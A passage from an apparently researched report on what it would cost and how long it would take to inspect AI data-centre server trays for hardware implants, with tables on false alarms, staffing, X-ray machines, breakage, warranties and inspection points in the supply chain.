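| Share of parts wrongly flagged | 5,000-part boards with an alarm | Analyst hours per 1,000 boards | 17,000-part boards with an alarm | Analyst hours per 1,000 boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 833 | Almost all | 2,833 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 83 | 82% | 283 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 8 | 16% | 28 |

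Ten minutes is only a middle guess. A person can dismiss an obvious false alarm, such as a reflection, in a few seconds. An unfamiliar part could take an hour or more if the analyst has to ask the manufacturer about it. If every alarm took an hour, a thousand of the 17,000-part boards in the middle row would need 1,700 analyst hours.

One alarm in 10,000 parts is also better than factory X-ray machines achieve on their own. ViTrox's *V810Ai QX1* gives a rate of 500 to 1,000 alarms per million, five to ten times as high, though the company may count joints instead of parts. CAE Online's *Used AGILENT / HP / HEWLETT-PACKARD / KEYSIGHT 5DX Series 3*, a dealer's listing for an old machine that runs Windows NT, gives the same range. Makers may have used better software to check more difficult joints instead of reducing alarms, but the similar rates are a reason not to expect a quick fall.

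The practical approach is for a technician to spend a few seconds on each flagged part and send only those that still look odd to an analyst. In the middle estimate for a full camera inspection, the software flags 170 parts per tray. The technician would have to dismiss 98% of them to leave 3.4 for the analyst, which is one in 10,000 of the 34,000 components on the two main boards.

Too many false alarms also make operators more likely to miss real defects. In an undated article, *Adding AXI to a PCBA Test Process*, Paul Groome, a manager at the test-equipment maker Teradyne, works through an example in which two machines check a board with 15,000 solder joints. Both find an average of 3.42 real defects per board, but one also raises 7.5 false alarms per board and the other raises 60. Operators let 0.77 real defects per board through to the next test with the first machine and 1.28 with the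 second, because the extra false alarms give them more chances to make mistakes and put them under more pressure.

False alarms also determined whether the X-ray machine saved money. For a factory making 10,000 boards a year, Groome calculated that the first machine would cut the yearly cost of testing and repair by $97,946, while the second would raise it by $137,184. The difference is about $23.50 a board, including the cost of good parts that operators threw away by mistake. These figures come from a model, and Teradyne sold the kind of machine that did better in it. It is still plausible that more false alarms raise costs, and this effect would matter more in a search for implants, where an operator might see thousands of false alarms and no implant.

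The formula treats each alarm as independent, so it overstates the work when many alarms have the same cause. If the manufacturer switches to a new supplier for a capacitor, the software may flag that capacitor on thousands of boards, but the analyst only has to investigate it once. Clearing alarms in groups could save most of the work. However, an attacker in the factory could exploit this grouping, because an implant on every board would look like an ordinary design change.

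### What a reference scan saves

Christopher Walker of Sandia National Laboratories compares X-ray scans of boards with a golden reference. In *Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis* (2022), he argues that the reference makes each board faster to evaluate and the result more reliable, but he does not say by how much.

The example board has 16 layers and measures 11 by 16 inches (28 by 41 centimetres), close to the size of a large server board. Sandia's software lays the scan over a trusted scan or the design files, one layer at a time, and the analyst switches between the two to spot differences. At the time, the analyst still had to line up the scan with the design files by hand.

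The comparison revealed a broken trace, a layer that had shifted by roughly 25 to 75 micrometres, and some holes with copper rings thinner than the 25 micrometres the standard required. Sandia needed a resolution of 12 to 16 micrometres to measure the rings, but at that resolution the board was too big to rotate fully in the machine. The team therefore scanned over about 275 degrees and started with the area around one important chip.

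All of these faults turned out to come from poor workmanship. Walker notes that they could easily have been signs of a counterfeit instead, which is why the analyst's job is hard to automate. The software found the shifted layer, but a person still had to work out how it got there.

Without a reference, the analyst has to reconstruct the design first. *A Framework for PCB Design File Reconstruction from X-ray CT Annotations* describes software that turns CT images into a board layout that opens in ordinary design programs. Sobolewski, Koblah and Forte tested it on three layers of their own test board. The software rebuilt 38 traces accurately on the first layer but had trouble connecting very short ones, and it drew eight-sided holes as circles. People had to outline the solder pads by hand and label each outline as a pad, a trace or a hole. On a server board with thousands of connections,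 this could take an analyst days or weeks, and every mistake in the reconstruction could cause another false alarm.

The Sandia method is therefore the one to plan for. A buyer would build one good reference for each version of each board, with the manufacturer's help if possible, and reuse it. Programming a factory X-ray machine for a new board takes up to a day and a half of an operator's time, which would cost around $900, or less than a dollar per board when spread over a thousand boards.

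### Cost per tray

The table combines these figures for one compute tray. It uses the earlier estimates of person-hours for opening and rebuilding trays, and leaves out camera equipment, which would add a few dollars at most. One part in 10,000 raises an alarm, which an analyst reviews for ten minutes in the middle case, two minutes in the low case and an hour in the high case. With only the lid off, the inspector sees about half the parts, so about half as many raise alarms. The two X-ray rows show only the cost added to a full inspection, which already includes removing the boards.

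| Inspection | Machine time | Technician or operator | Analyst | Total | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lid off | – | $60 | $43 | $100 | $40 to $420 |
| Camera, full, GB200 or GB300 | – | $342 | $85 | $430 | $230 to $1,160 |
| Camera, full, Vera Rubin | – | $186 | $85 | $270 | $100 to $940 |
| Extra for a fast X-ray of both main boards | $4 | $13 | $85 | $100 | $30 to $530 |
| Extra for a wiring scan of both main boards | $5,760 | $150 | $2,400 | $8,300 | $2,700 to $32,000 |

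In the low, middle and high cases, the wiring scan takes half a day, three days and five days per board. The low and high cases use the $2.05 million machine. An analyst spends two, eight or 40 hours on each board. Those hours are a guess, and they assume the analyst has a good reference and software to compare the scans. If a clean scan requires removing the components, the buyer also loses the boards, which would probably cost far more than the inspection.

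A flat X-ray of a closed tray would cost about as much as lifting the lid, but it would mainly find larger devices. Handling the tray takes up to an hour and costs up to $60. Fifteen minutes on a $1 million X-ray machine adds $19 if the machine runs two shifts a day, and ten minutes of an analyst's time adds $25.

The price of the machine has almost no effect on the cost of a fast X-ray. Doubling it would add $4 per tray, while doubling the time an analyst spends on each alarm would add $85. A buyer choosing between two factory machines should therefore be willing to pay more for the one that raises fewer false alarms.

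### Why factory inspection is cheaper

Factories X-ray boards for much less than this. In Circuits Assembly in 2007, Agilent marketing engineer James Benson described a cost model for a manufacturer making 600,000 boards a year, each with 4,000 components and 15,000 joints. The modeled cost of X-ray inspection and repair was $10.50 to $12 a board at US wages and $3 to $5 in low-wage regions. Repairs, not counting replacement parts, made up about 52% of the cost, which leaves $5 to $6 a board for everything else at US wages. That is about $8 to $9 today, since US consumer prices have risen by roughly 60%.

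Microvista quotes a similar price, €8.78 per part, for scanning 1,800 steering gears to find a broken plastic pulley inside.

A fast X-ray of a server board is estimated to cost about $50, excluding taking the tray apart. That is roughly six times Agilent's estimate without repairs. Analysts account for $42 of the $50. An analyst who isn't sure about an extra chip has to find out what it is, whereas a factory operator who isn't sure about a solder joint can have it resoldered, which costs little even if the joint was fine.

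Factories can also save money in ways that a buyer looking for implants mostly can't. Benson recommended moving production to places with lower wages, but a buyer worried about who has handled the servers would hesitate to ship them abroad for inspection. Factories can also X-ray only some of their boards, which Benson considered effective when few boards have faults, later tests catch most of the remaining faults, and a failure in the customer's hands costs little. Implants may well be rare, but later tests are likely to miss them, and the theft of a model's weights would be very expensive.

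## What would it take to inspect a whole cluster, and how does the bill compare with the hardware?

Taking apart every compute tray in the reference cluster, photographing the boards and giving each main board a fast X-ray would cost about $13 million, or a quarter of one percent of the hardware's $5.5 billion cost. The work would need about 370 technicians and operators, 70 analysts and six X-ray machines for three months. Trays broken during the work could easily cost more than the inspection. Scanning the wiring inside every main board as well would cost over $200 million and need about 2,500 CT machines.

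### How fast racks arrive

Published build times are hard to compare because companies measure from different starting points. In its *S-1/A*, a filing with the US securities regulator, SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus online in 122 days and the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days. Both are Memphis data centres of xAI, the AI company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. SpaceX's benchmark for the rest of the industry is about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site.

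*Colossus 2* (2026) is one of a series of timelines that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch dates the start of land clearing at Colossus 2 to late February 2025 and has the first cluster online in October, nearly eight months later. SpaceX must have started counting its 91 days after land clearing began, perhaps once the building was ready for servers.

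Sources also give different build times for New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs a data centre for Anthropic. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and has those seven buildings operational in June 2025, 16 months later.

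An inspector needs to know how many racks arrive each day once a building can take them. The table gives estimates for four sites. For sites that don't use NVL72 racks, the last column gives the NVL72 equivalent.

| Site and period | Hardware added | Days | Racks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, August to September 2024 | 75,000 GPUs | 22 | 47 (equivalent) |
| Colossus, doubling to 200,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs | 92 | 15 (equivalent) |
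| Colossus 2, October 2025 to April 2026 | 110,000 GPUs | 169 | 9 |
| Colossus 2, April to June 2026 | 220,000 GPUs | 70 | 44 |
| Abilene, first building, June to September 2025 | 50,000 GPUs | About 90 | 8 |
| Abilene, last six buildings, December 2025 to November 2026 | 302,400 GPUs | 312 | 13 |
| New Carlisle, five buildings, December 2025 to March 2026 | 284 megawatts | 90 | 21 (equivalent) |

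The 92 days come from xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, and the other periods come from Epoch. xAI's page also lists 276 days from breaking ground to 200,000 GPUs. That is two months longer than the 122 and 92 days combined, so the company seems to have left out a gap between the two phases. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so its rate is the added power divided by 147 kilowatts, the power that Epoch's figures for Abilene imply for each rack and its share of the other computing equipment.

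Most of these dates are Epoch's estimates of when a building or cluster started working, and the racks may have arrived weeks earlier. Operators can also fill several buildings at once. At Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle equips for OpenAI, the last two buildings came online 52 days after the previous two, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). All four buildings already had roofs in July, so Oracle probably worked on both pairs at once. If it had filled one pair after the other, it would have had to install 27 racks a day.

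The 44 racks a day at Colossus 2 come to about 300 a week, nearly a third of the roughly 1,000 a week that NVIDIA said it was producing in August 2025. SpaceX's filing supports the number of GPUs, but Epoch inferred the dates partly from cooling equipment, so the true rate could be quite a bit lower.

### The reference cluster

The reference cluster is the size of two Abilene buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its estimates, adds 100,800 GPUs for each new pair of buildings, which is exactly 1,400 racks. The first pair took about six months to fill. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025 and had delivered more than 96,000 GPUs by the time of the investor call covered in Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure*. Epoch estimates that both buildings were operating by late December.

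The worked example assumes the racks arrive over 90 days. Oracle took twice as long to fill the first two buildings, but SpaceX took 91 days for a cluster of 110,000 GPUs. The assumption also fits within the 150 days that Epoch AI allows by default between a finished roof and a working building, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

At this pace, 15 or 16 racks arrive on an average day. They contain 280 compute trays with 560 main boards, and 140 switch trays.

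### How many machines and people?

The number of machines needed is:

machines = boards × hours per board ÷ usable machine-hours in the window

A machine usable for 16 hours a day provides 1,440 hours in 90 days. It might run two shifts, or run around the clock and lose a third of its time to loading, failed scans, calibration and repairs.

A fast X-ray takes two or three minutes, plus loading. Allowing ten minutes per board leaves time to scan crowded boards at higher resolution and to repeat scans. The 50,400 main boards then need 8,400 machine-hours. At 1,440 hours per machine, that works out to 5.8, so six machines are enough. At three minutes per board, two would be enough.

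At three days per board, inspecting the same boards would take 3.6 million machine-hours and require 2,520 machines, or 1,680 if every machine ran around the clock. A single CT machine takes six to 18 months to deliver, so manufacturers probably could not supply thousands.

The same formula works for people. A full-time employee works about 514 hours in 90 days and spends perhaps 400 of those inspecting trays, after breaks, training and slack. The table applies this to the earlier estimates of one hour of labour to check a tray with the lid off and 5.7 hours to take a GB200 or GB300 tray apart. Each row after the second includes the work in the row above.

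| Programme | Technicians and operators | Analysts | X-ray or CT machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph every compute tray, lid off | 63 | 18 | None |
| Photograph every compute tray, taken apart | 360 | 36 | None |
| Add a fast X-ray of every main board | 370 | 71 | 6 |
| Add a wiring scan of every main board | 500 | 1,080 | 2,526 |

Hiring 360 technicians for three months is a large but plausible task for a project worth billions of dollars. They would need about 100 workbenches if each were used 16 hours a day. Vera Rubin trays take less time to disassemble, so 25,200 of them would need about 195 technicians.

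The analysts would be harder to find. The wiring scan takes eight hours of an analyst's time per board, so it needs more than a thousand analysts. Even a buyer with unlimited money for CT machines would probably fail to hire that many. Better comparison software might greatly reduce the number, but the eight-hour estimate is already based on software doing much of the comparison.

These programmes leave out the 12,600 switch trays. There are half as many switch trays as compute trays, so inspecting them would add about half to the work if each took as long. Each probably takes less time, because a switch tray in the GB200 design has only two large chips. The buyer would also have to decide what to do about 11,200 power shelves, 2,800 small management switches and the network equipment outside the racks, since an attacker who knows that inspectors open only compute trays would tamper with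 other equipment.

### Queues, breakdowns and uneven deliveries

Six machines can scan 576 boards a day, only 16 more than arrive. Even at this load, ordinary randomness isn't much of a problem. The Erlang C formula, a standard way to estimate waiting times when arrivals and scan times vary at random, gives an average wait of about an hour with six machines and about two minutes with eight.

Breakdowns matter more. If one of the six machines fails for a week, the other five fall behind by 80 boards a day, leaving a backlog of 560. After the repair, the six machines can clear only 16 boards of the backlog a day, so catching up takes another five weeks. A seventh machine, at about $500,000, is a cheap safeguard because the other six can still keep up when one fails.

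Deliveries are also uneven. If half the racks arrive in the last 30 days, the inspectors receive 840 boards a day. Six machines would finish two weeks after the last delivery, while nine would keep up. If all 1,400 racks came at the 44 a day estimated for Colossus 2, delivery would take a month and the buyer would need 17 machines. Buying those machines would cost about $8.5 million, which is still small compared with the price of the servers.

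Adding people is harder than adding machines. Taking apart every tray at 44 racks a day would need about 1,000 technicians for that one month, and newly trained technicians are slower and break more. A queue would probably form at the workbenches while the X-ray machines stood idle. A buyer who expects a burst of deliveries could open every tray on arrival and take apart only as many as the crew can handle, or accept a backlog.

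A queue also ties up hardware. If each tray is away for a day of inspection, about 280 trays are out of their racks at any time. A wiring scan takes about four and a half days per tray, counting the machines' lost time, even if two machines scan the tray's boards in parallel. About 1,260 trays, or 5% of the cluster, would be out at any time.

### What the hardware costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, such as the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment. An NVL72 rack draws at least 132 kilowatts, so 1,400 of them draw about 185 megawatts. At $30 billion per gigawatt, their hardware costs $5.5 billion, or $3.9 million per rack.

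Epoch's newer figures for Abilene put the total capital cost of each pair of buildings at $7.8 billion, close to the $8.1 billion implied by $44 billion per gigawatt.

Other estimates of cost per gigawatt can differ widely because they measure different things. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the broker Bernstein put the total at $35 billion, while NVIDIA had given $50 to $60 billion. Bernstein thought NVIDIA was looking ahead to more expensive generations of hardware. At the broker's $5.9 million per rack, including $2.5 million of physical infrastructure, $35 billion per gigawatt implies about 170 kilowatts per rack, so Bernstein's gigawatt presumably includes the power for cooling.

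Prices per rack are easier to use, and they have risen with each generation. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), published on a venture capital firm's site, relies on recent purchase orders for the GB300. Purchase orders are better evidence than quotes, but these were small, and the largest buyers should pay less. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* relies on an unnamed source, and the same site's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485 percent* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate.

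| Basis | Price per rack | 1,400 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, $30 billion per gigawatt | $3.9 million | $5.5 billion |
| Bernstein, GB200 computing hardware | $3.4 million | $4.8 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, GB200 | $2.8 to $3.4 million | $3.9 to $4.8 billion |
| Data Gravity, GB300 | Just under $5.0 million | $7.0 billion |
| Tom's Hardware, GB300 | $6 to $6.5 million | $8.4 to $9.1 billion |
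| Morgan Stanley, Vera Rubin | $7.8 million | $10.9 billion |

Epoch's figure also covers hardware outside the rack, while most of the others cover only the rack. For a cluster ordered today, $5.5 billion is probably too low, which would make inspection a smaller share of the price than the percentages given here. The share would fall most for a Vera Rubin cluster, because its racks cost about twice as much and its trays take about half as long to inspect.

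### The price of each programme

At the earlier costs per tray, photographing all 25,200 compute trays with their lids off would cost about $2.5 million, and taking them all apart would cost $10.8 million. The fast X-ray would add $2.5 million and the wiring scan $209 million.

The first three figures are mostly wages, and they could be somewhat low. They include pay only for hours spent inspecting, and paying the crew for all 514 hours would raise wages by nearly 30%. They also include X-ray machines at an hourly rate. Buying six would cost about $3 million, although the buyer could use them on the next cluster or sell them.

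How the buyer pays for the machines matters much more for the wiring scan. The $209 million assumes that each CT machine stays busy for five years, so this cluster is charged for only a small part of that time. Buying 2,520 machines at $1 million each would cost $2.5 billion, almost half as much as the servers. If the buyer then resold them at a 60% loss, which is what the seller of a used X-ray machine from Airbus stood to lose, the loss would be $1.5 billion. Renting them for 12 weeks at Microvista's prices would cost €250 million to €380 million, assuming that many were available to rent.

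### Broken trays

Compute trays make up about 87% of a rack's value, according to Data Gravity. At the price of Epoch's cheaper rack, each tray is worth about $190,000. Taking a tray apart, photographing it and X-raying its boards costs about $530, so if the crew ruins more than one tray in 360, the damage costs more than the inspection.

Figures for how often technicians ruin AI server trays are hard to find. Most of the assembly mistakes in NVIDIA's early factories were presumably fixable, and the labour estimates already include time to fix them. A scratched cable is worse because someone has to replace it. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the cables between a Blackwell tray's network chips and its front sockets as extremely vulnerable to scratches and to damage at their ends.

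NVIDIA got rid of these cables in the Vera Rubin tray, so opening one should be safer, but removing its cold plates may not be. A single cold-plate module covers each entire main board, including the memory and the power circuits, and the layer between the GPU and the plate is liquid metal. Liquid metal conducts electricity, so a stray drop could short out a board. The crew would also have to clean off the old liquid metal and apply a fresh layer without scratching the gold plating, which Chu and colleagues explain stops the metal from corroding the copper.

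A reasonable guess is that taking every tray apart would do as much damage as ruining one tray in 200, with minor damage counted in proportion. That is 126 trays, or $24 million. The true rate could be between one in 1,000 and one in 50. Lifting only the lid disturbs much less and would do perhaps a tenth of the damage, or $2.4 million.

The price of a ruined board could also be higher. Waygate's client lost $300,000 to $500,000 on every AI data-centre board it cut up, partly because, according to Baker Hughes, it could no longer repair or refurbish the board. At that price, losing the 252 main boards in 126 trays would cost $76 million to $126 million. This is best treated as an upper limit for an NVL72, because each of the client's boards was worth more than a whole GB300 compute tray at Data Gravity's prices.

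Deliberately sacrificing boards may be the only way to get a clean scan of the wiring. Ten boards would cost $3 million to $5 million by the client's figures, or about $1 million if each board costs half as much as a tray. Sacrificing every main board would mean buying most of the cluster again.

The table shows the cost of inspection plus the guesses about the cost of damage. Each row again includes the work in the row above, except that lifting the lid is an alternative to taking the tray apart. The low end of each range combines all the low estimates and the high end combines all the high ones, so the true cost is unlikely to be at either end.

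| Programme | Inspection | Damage | Total | Range | Share of $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, lid off | $2.5 million | $2.4 million | $5 million | $1.5 to $20 million | 0.1% |
| Photograph, taken apart | $10.8 million | $24 million | $35 million | $11 to $125 million | 0.6% |
| Add fast X-ray | $13.4 million | $24 million | $37 million | $11 to $138 million | 0.7% |
| Add wiring scan | $222 million | $24 million | $246 million | $79 to $945 million | 4.5% |

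Once the trays are apart, the fast X-ray adds only about 7% to the total cost and shows parts that a camera can't see. The buyer's larger decision is whether to remove the cold plates, since that raises the total cost sevenfold, mostly because of damage. A practice run on 200 trays would be too small to measure a breakage rate of one in 200 accurately, but it would show whether the crew is breaking one in 20.

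### Warranties and spare trays

A GB300 rack comes with a three-year warranty, according to Data Gravity. Opening the trays without the manufacturer's agreement could put that warranty at risk. The warranty's value depends on how often the hardware fails and who pays for repairs, but if it were worth only 1% of the purchase price, losing it would cost $55 million, four times the cost of inspecting every tray with cameras and a fast X-ray.

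The buyer should therefore get the manufacturer's permission in writing, or pay the manufacturer's technicians to do the work. If they charged three times the assumed $60 an hour, taking every tray apart would cost about $17 million more, still far less than losing a warranty worth 1%. A buyer who suspects the manufacturer could have its own people watch and take the photographs. Some buyers may have less to lose, because, according to the source quoted by Tom's Hardware, many of the rack prices in circulation don't include a proper warranty.

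The crew also needs spare trays to replace any that break or that an analyst wants to keep as suspicious. Stocking spares for 1% of the compute trays, or 252, would cost about $48 million. Most of that money isn't lost, because the buyer would also need spares for trays that fail in normal use. Epoch AI's data centre cost model puts wear and financing at 24% of the price of servers per year. At that rate, keeping 252 spares on a shelf for 90 days costs just under $3 million.

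### One gigawatt

A gigawatt of server power runs about 7,600 racks, or 5.4 reference clusters, containing $30 billion of IT hardware. The largest sites are already around this size. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, though that figure covers more than the servers.

Inspecting a gigawatt cluster with cameras and a fast X-ray would cost about $73 million, and damage to one tray in 200 would add $130 million. The total is still 0.7% of the hardware cost, because nearly every inspection cost rises with the number of trays. It is a little under 0.5% of the full $44 billion cost of the data centre. Adding the wiring scan would bring the total to about $1.3 billion.

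A gigawatt of servers takes longer to arrive, so the crew doesn't have to be five times as big. Epoch found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, including power for cooling. At the average pace of Colossus 2 from October 2025 to June 2026, 7,600 racks would take about 13 months to arrive. Inspecting them over a year would take eight fast X-ray machines and about 490 technicians, a third more than the reference cluster needs for its three months. The wiring scan would still need about 3,400 CT machines.

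Large operators could keep a permanent inspection crew. Oracle reported delivering more than 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in its 2026 fiscal year and expected to deliver almost another gigawatt in the following quarter (*From the Q4 earnings call*, 2026). At that rate, several reference clusters would arrive every quarter, and a crew that had inspected one should work faster and break fewer trays on the next. Inspecting only a share of the servers would cut the bill roughly in proportion.

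## When does inspection hold up a cluster, and when does it not?

Inspection delays a cluster only if the servers would otherwise be the last thing ready. In that case, inspection adds about a day if the crew is large enough to keep up with deliveries, and three months if the crew is half that size. At some sites the servers have to wait for power anyway, but a buyer can't count on that, because the racks themselves were late as recently as early 2025.

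### Critical path and slack

Building a cluster involves two long chains of work. In one, factories assemble boards, build them into trays, fill and test the racks, and ship them. In the other, builders put up the data centre and connect its power and cooling. When both are done, technicians install the racks, connect the network and run acceptance tests. The critical path, the longest chain of tasks from start to finish, sets the date when the cluster can open. Every other task has some slack, which is how late it can run without changing that date.

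If the last racks of the reference cluster arrive on day 90 but the building has no power until day 120, the racks have 30 days of slack, and an inspection that fits into those days does not delay the cluster. If the building has instead had power since day 60, the last racks have no slack, and each day of inspection delays the full cluster by a day. The buyer could still use the racks that are already running.

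### How long each step takes

Most steps in the server chain take hours or days. Workers assemble a GB200 tray in two to three hours and a Vera Rubin tray in about five minutes, and the manufacturer then tests it. ASUS, which sells Vera Rubin racks, describes six layers of tests, starting with single trays (known in the industry as L10) and continuing with the full rack (L11). The tests check the hardware, firmware, management controller and the speed of the links between GPUs, and they include repeated power cycling under heavy load and NVIDIA's own diagnostics. A rack that fails a test can't move on until engineers have found the cause, fixed it and tested again.

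Published factory test times per rack are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Shedletsky, whose company makes cameras that check trays during assembly. She says the cameras speed up final system builds by up to 14 days. That is a vendor's best case, but it implies that the last factory stages, including rework and repeated tests, have sometimes taken more than two weeks. Beyond rack tests, Supermicro's *Rack Scale Solutions for Modern Data Centers* advertises testing whole clusters at the factory (L12). This includes burn-in, a long run under heavy load that exposes early failures.

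The best figures for work on site come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that received its first Vera Rubin rack on 31 May 2026. According to Mentat's *Six hours off the truck*, a secondary summary, technicians had the rack wired, cooled and through its diagnostics in about six and a half hours. The rack then needed a 147-hour stress test, just over six days, before it could run customers' work. CoreWeave (2026) announced a "fully validated and operational" rack on 1 June, too early for that phrase to include the completed stress test.

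A company's first rack of a new generation gets a lot of attention, so the thousandth may take longer. Some work is also done before the rack is installed. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, an installer's marketing page, says that flushing the cooling system three times with deionized water takes 12 to 16 hours. Software setup is quicker. ASUS says its automated tools set up a GB200 or GB300 rack in about 30 minutes. Operators then test groups of racks together, because some faults appear only at scale. CoreWeave's *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* describes one such test on 576 GPUs, or eight racks.

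A rack therefore needs about a week on site even if nothing goes wrong. The building takes far longer. By default, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), of the data centre research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering the building. Most critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive, and a grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas.

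### A steady line and a growing queue

Taking apart all 25,200 compute trays in the reference cluster would take about 144,000 hours of labour, but it would delay the cluster by far less than that because the crew works on many trays at once. About 280 trays arrive each day. If the crew can finish 280 a day, each tray is away for about a day, and the last trays, which arrive on day 90, are ready on day 91.

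A crew that is too small builds up a queue. If trays arrive at a steady rate over a delivery period, the last one waits:

wait = delivery period × (trays arriving per day ÷ trays inspected per day − 1)

The full inspection needs 360 technicians to keep pace. A crew of 300 finishes 233 trays a day, so the queue grows by 47 trays a day and reaches about 4,200 by day 90. Clearing it takes another 18 days.

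The table shows the delay to the last tray, including the one day it takes to inspect that tray. Slack is the time between the last delivery and the day the building is ready.

| Technicians | Trays inspected per day | Queue on day 90 | Delay with no slack | Delay with 30 days of slack | Delay with 60 days of slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 280 | None | 1 day | None | None |
| 300 | 233 | 4,200 trays | 19 days | None | None |
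| 240 | 187 | 8,400 trays | 46 days | 16 days | None |
| 180 | 140 | 12,600 trays | 91 days | 61 days | 31 days |

The average tray waits about half as long as the last one, so a buyer who starts using racks as they become ready loses less than the table suggests. A buyer who is sure of some slack can also hire fewer technicians. About 270 would be enough with 30 days of slack, but that would be too few if the power came on early.

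A held tray can delay a whole rack. If analysts set aside one tray in a hundred for a closer look, about one rack in six would be missing at least one of its 18 compute trays. Without spare trays, a few slow investigations could hold up hundreds of racks.

The order of inspection and testing matters too. If the crew inspects a tray before the 147-hour test, that test also shows whether they reassembled it properly, so checking the reassembly adds no time. If they inspect it afterwards, the buyer has to repeat the test, which adds six days, or rely on a much shorter one.

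### Four places to inspect

A later inspection can catch more, because more people have had a chance to tamper with the server by then, but it is also more likely to delay the cluster. The table compares four places to inspect, assuming the inspection line has enough capacity. In every case the buyer has to trust the inspectors.

| Place | Added delay | Tampering it can no longer catch | Who else the buyer must trust |
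|---|---|---|---|
| Production line | Seconds for photographs, minutes for X-rays | Anything added during later assembly, shipping, storage or installation | Factory staff and everyone who handles the server later |
| End of the rack factory | About a day, plus any repeated tests | Anything added during shipping, storage or installation | Carriers, warehouse staff and installers |
| Warehouse near the site | About a day, or none if the racks are waiting for power | Anything added on the last trip or during installation | Warehouse staff after the inspection, local carriers and installers |
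| After installation | About a day, or a week with a repeated stress test | Anything added later, such as during repairs | Staff at the site |

The production line is by far the easiest place to inspect boards, because the cold plates aren't on them yet. But NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin supply chain covers more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. Most of these presumably make parts, so a buyer could concentrate on the plants that assemble boards and trays. Even so, few buyers could keep their own people at all of those plants.

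Inspectors at the end of the rack factory's line have to keep up with its output. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* reports that Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can make more than 1,000 server cabinets a week and expects to reach 2,000. If these were all GB300 racks, taking apart every compute tray would take about 3,300 technicians at the current rate and 6,600 at the higher one. A single buyer would need fewer, because it would inspect only its own racks. The best time to inspect is between the tray tests and the rack tests, so that the rack tests cover the reassembled trays. But if many reassembled trays failed, they would take up test stations that the factory needs for other customers' racks.

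An inspection in a warehouse near the site can catch tampering at the factory or during most of the journey, and it can include the packaging. Testing individual trays there doesn't require a data centre's power supply. About six test stations working 16 hours a day can run a 20-minute stress test on 280 trays a day. At roughly seven kilowatts per tray (a rack's power divided among its compute trays), the stations would draw under 50 kilowatts in total, and they would need liquid cooling. Testing whole racks there is much harder. *ASUS Thermal Lab Tour 2026 Testing AI Servers*, ServeTheHome's account of a visit that ASUS sponsored, describes a lab with 1.1 megawatts, enough for only about eight NVL72 racks at full load.

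The disadvantage of a warehouse is that racks may sit there for weeks, giving an attacker plenty of time to tamper with them. A buyer should therefore inspect them shortly before they leave, or guard them closely after an earlier inspection.

Inspecting after installation catches the most tampering, but takes working machines out of service. At 15 or 16 racks a day, with each rack repeating the 147-hour test, about 110 racks would be out at any time, or 8% of the cluster, compared with about 1% without the repeated test. The buyer would also want to finish before loading valuable model weights, because finding an implant later doesn't undo a theft. A cheaper option is to inspect trays that technicians have already taken out for repair. This adds little delay, but it covers the cluster slowly, and an attacker could be active in the meantime.

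### Reusing the factory's pictures

Shedletsky says the system from her company, Instrumental, automatically logs every image and test result, so many trays should already have a visual record that starts before the cold plates went on. A buyer could ask for the pictures of its trays and compare them using its own software, without slowing the factory.

Those pictures would also make a good reference for a later check. A crew near the site could do the one-hour lid-off check and compare each tray with its earlier picture, matched by serial number. That should cut false alarms a lot, because a factory substitution, such as a capacitor from a second supplier, would already appear in the earlier picture.

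This combination still leaves gaps. The later check doesn't cover the area under the cold plates, so it would miss a chip hidden there after the factory took its pictures. A dishonest factory could supply false pictures, though the buyer could make this risky by taking apart a few randomly chosen trays and comparing them with the pictures. The pictures may also be too coarse to show a two-millimetre chip, so the buyer would have to test this.

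Sharing inspection software between factories creates a further risk. Instrumental synchronizes its models across sites, and NVIDIA plans to let partners add their own findings to the shared models. A new factory benefits from the others' experience from the first day. But if an attacker got the shared model to classify an implant as normal variation, every factory using that model could miss the implant. A buyer can avoid this by running separate software on the raw pictures.

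The racks also need protection between the factory's last picture and the buyer's first check. Manufacturers already ship them as delicate cargo. ASUS uses anti-vibration packaging and air-cushioned transport, and ServeTheHome notes that many of the racks travel in climate-controlled trucks. Adding numbered seals to each tray and crate, photographing them and checking them on arrival would take minutes per rack. A skilled attacker with enough time may be able to open a seal and replace it convincingly, so seals are better at deterring a smuggler or a dishonest driver than an intelligence agency.

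### Electrical screening during existing tests

Factories and data centres already run servers for hours or days to test them, and a buyer could use that time to look for unusual electrical behaviour. One method is to measure a chip's power draw from moment to moment. Different instructions use slightly different amounts of power, so altered software can change the pattern.

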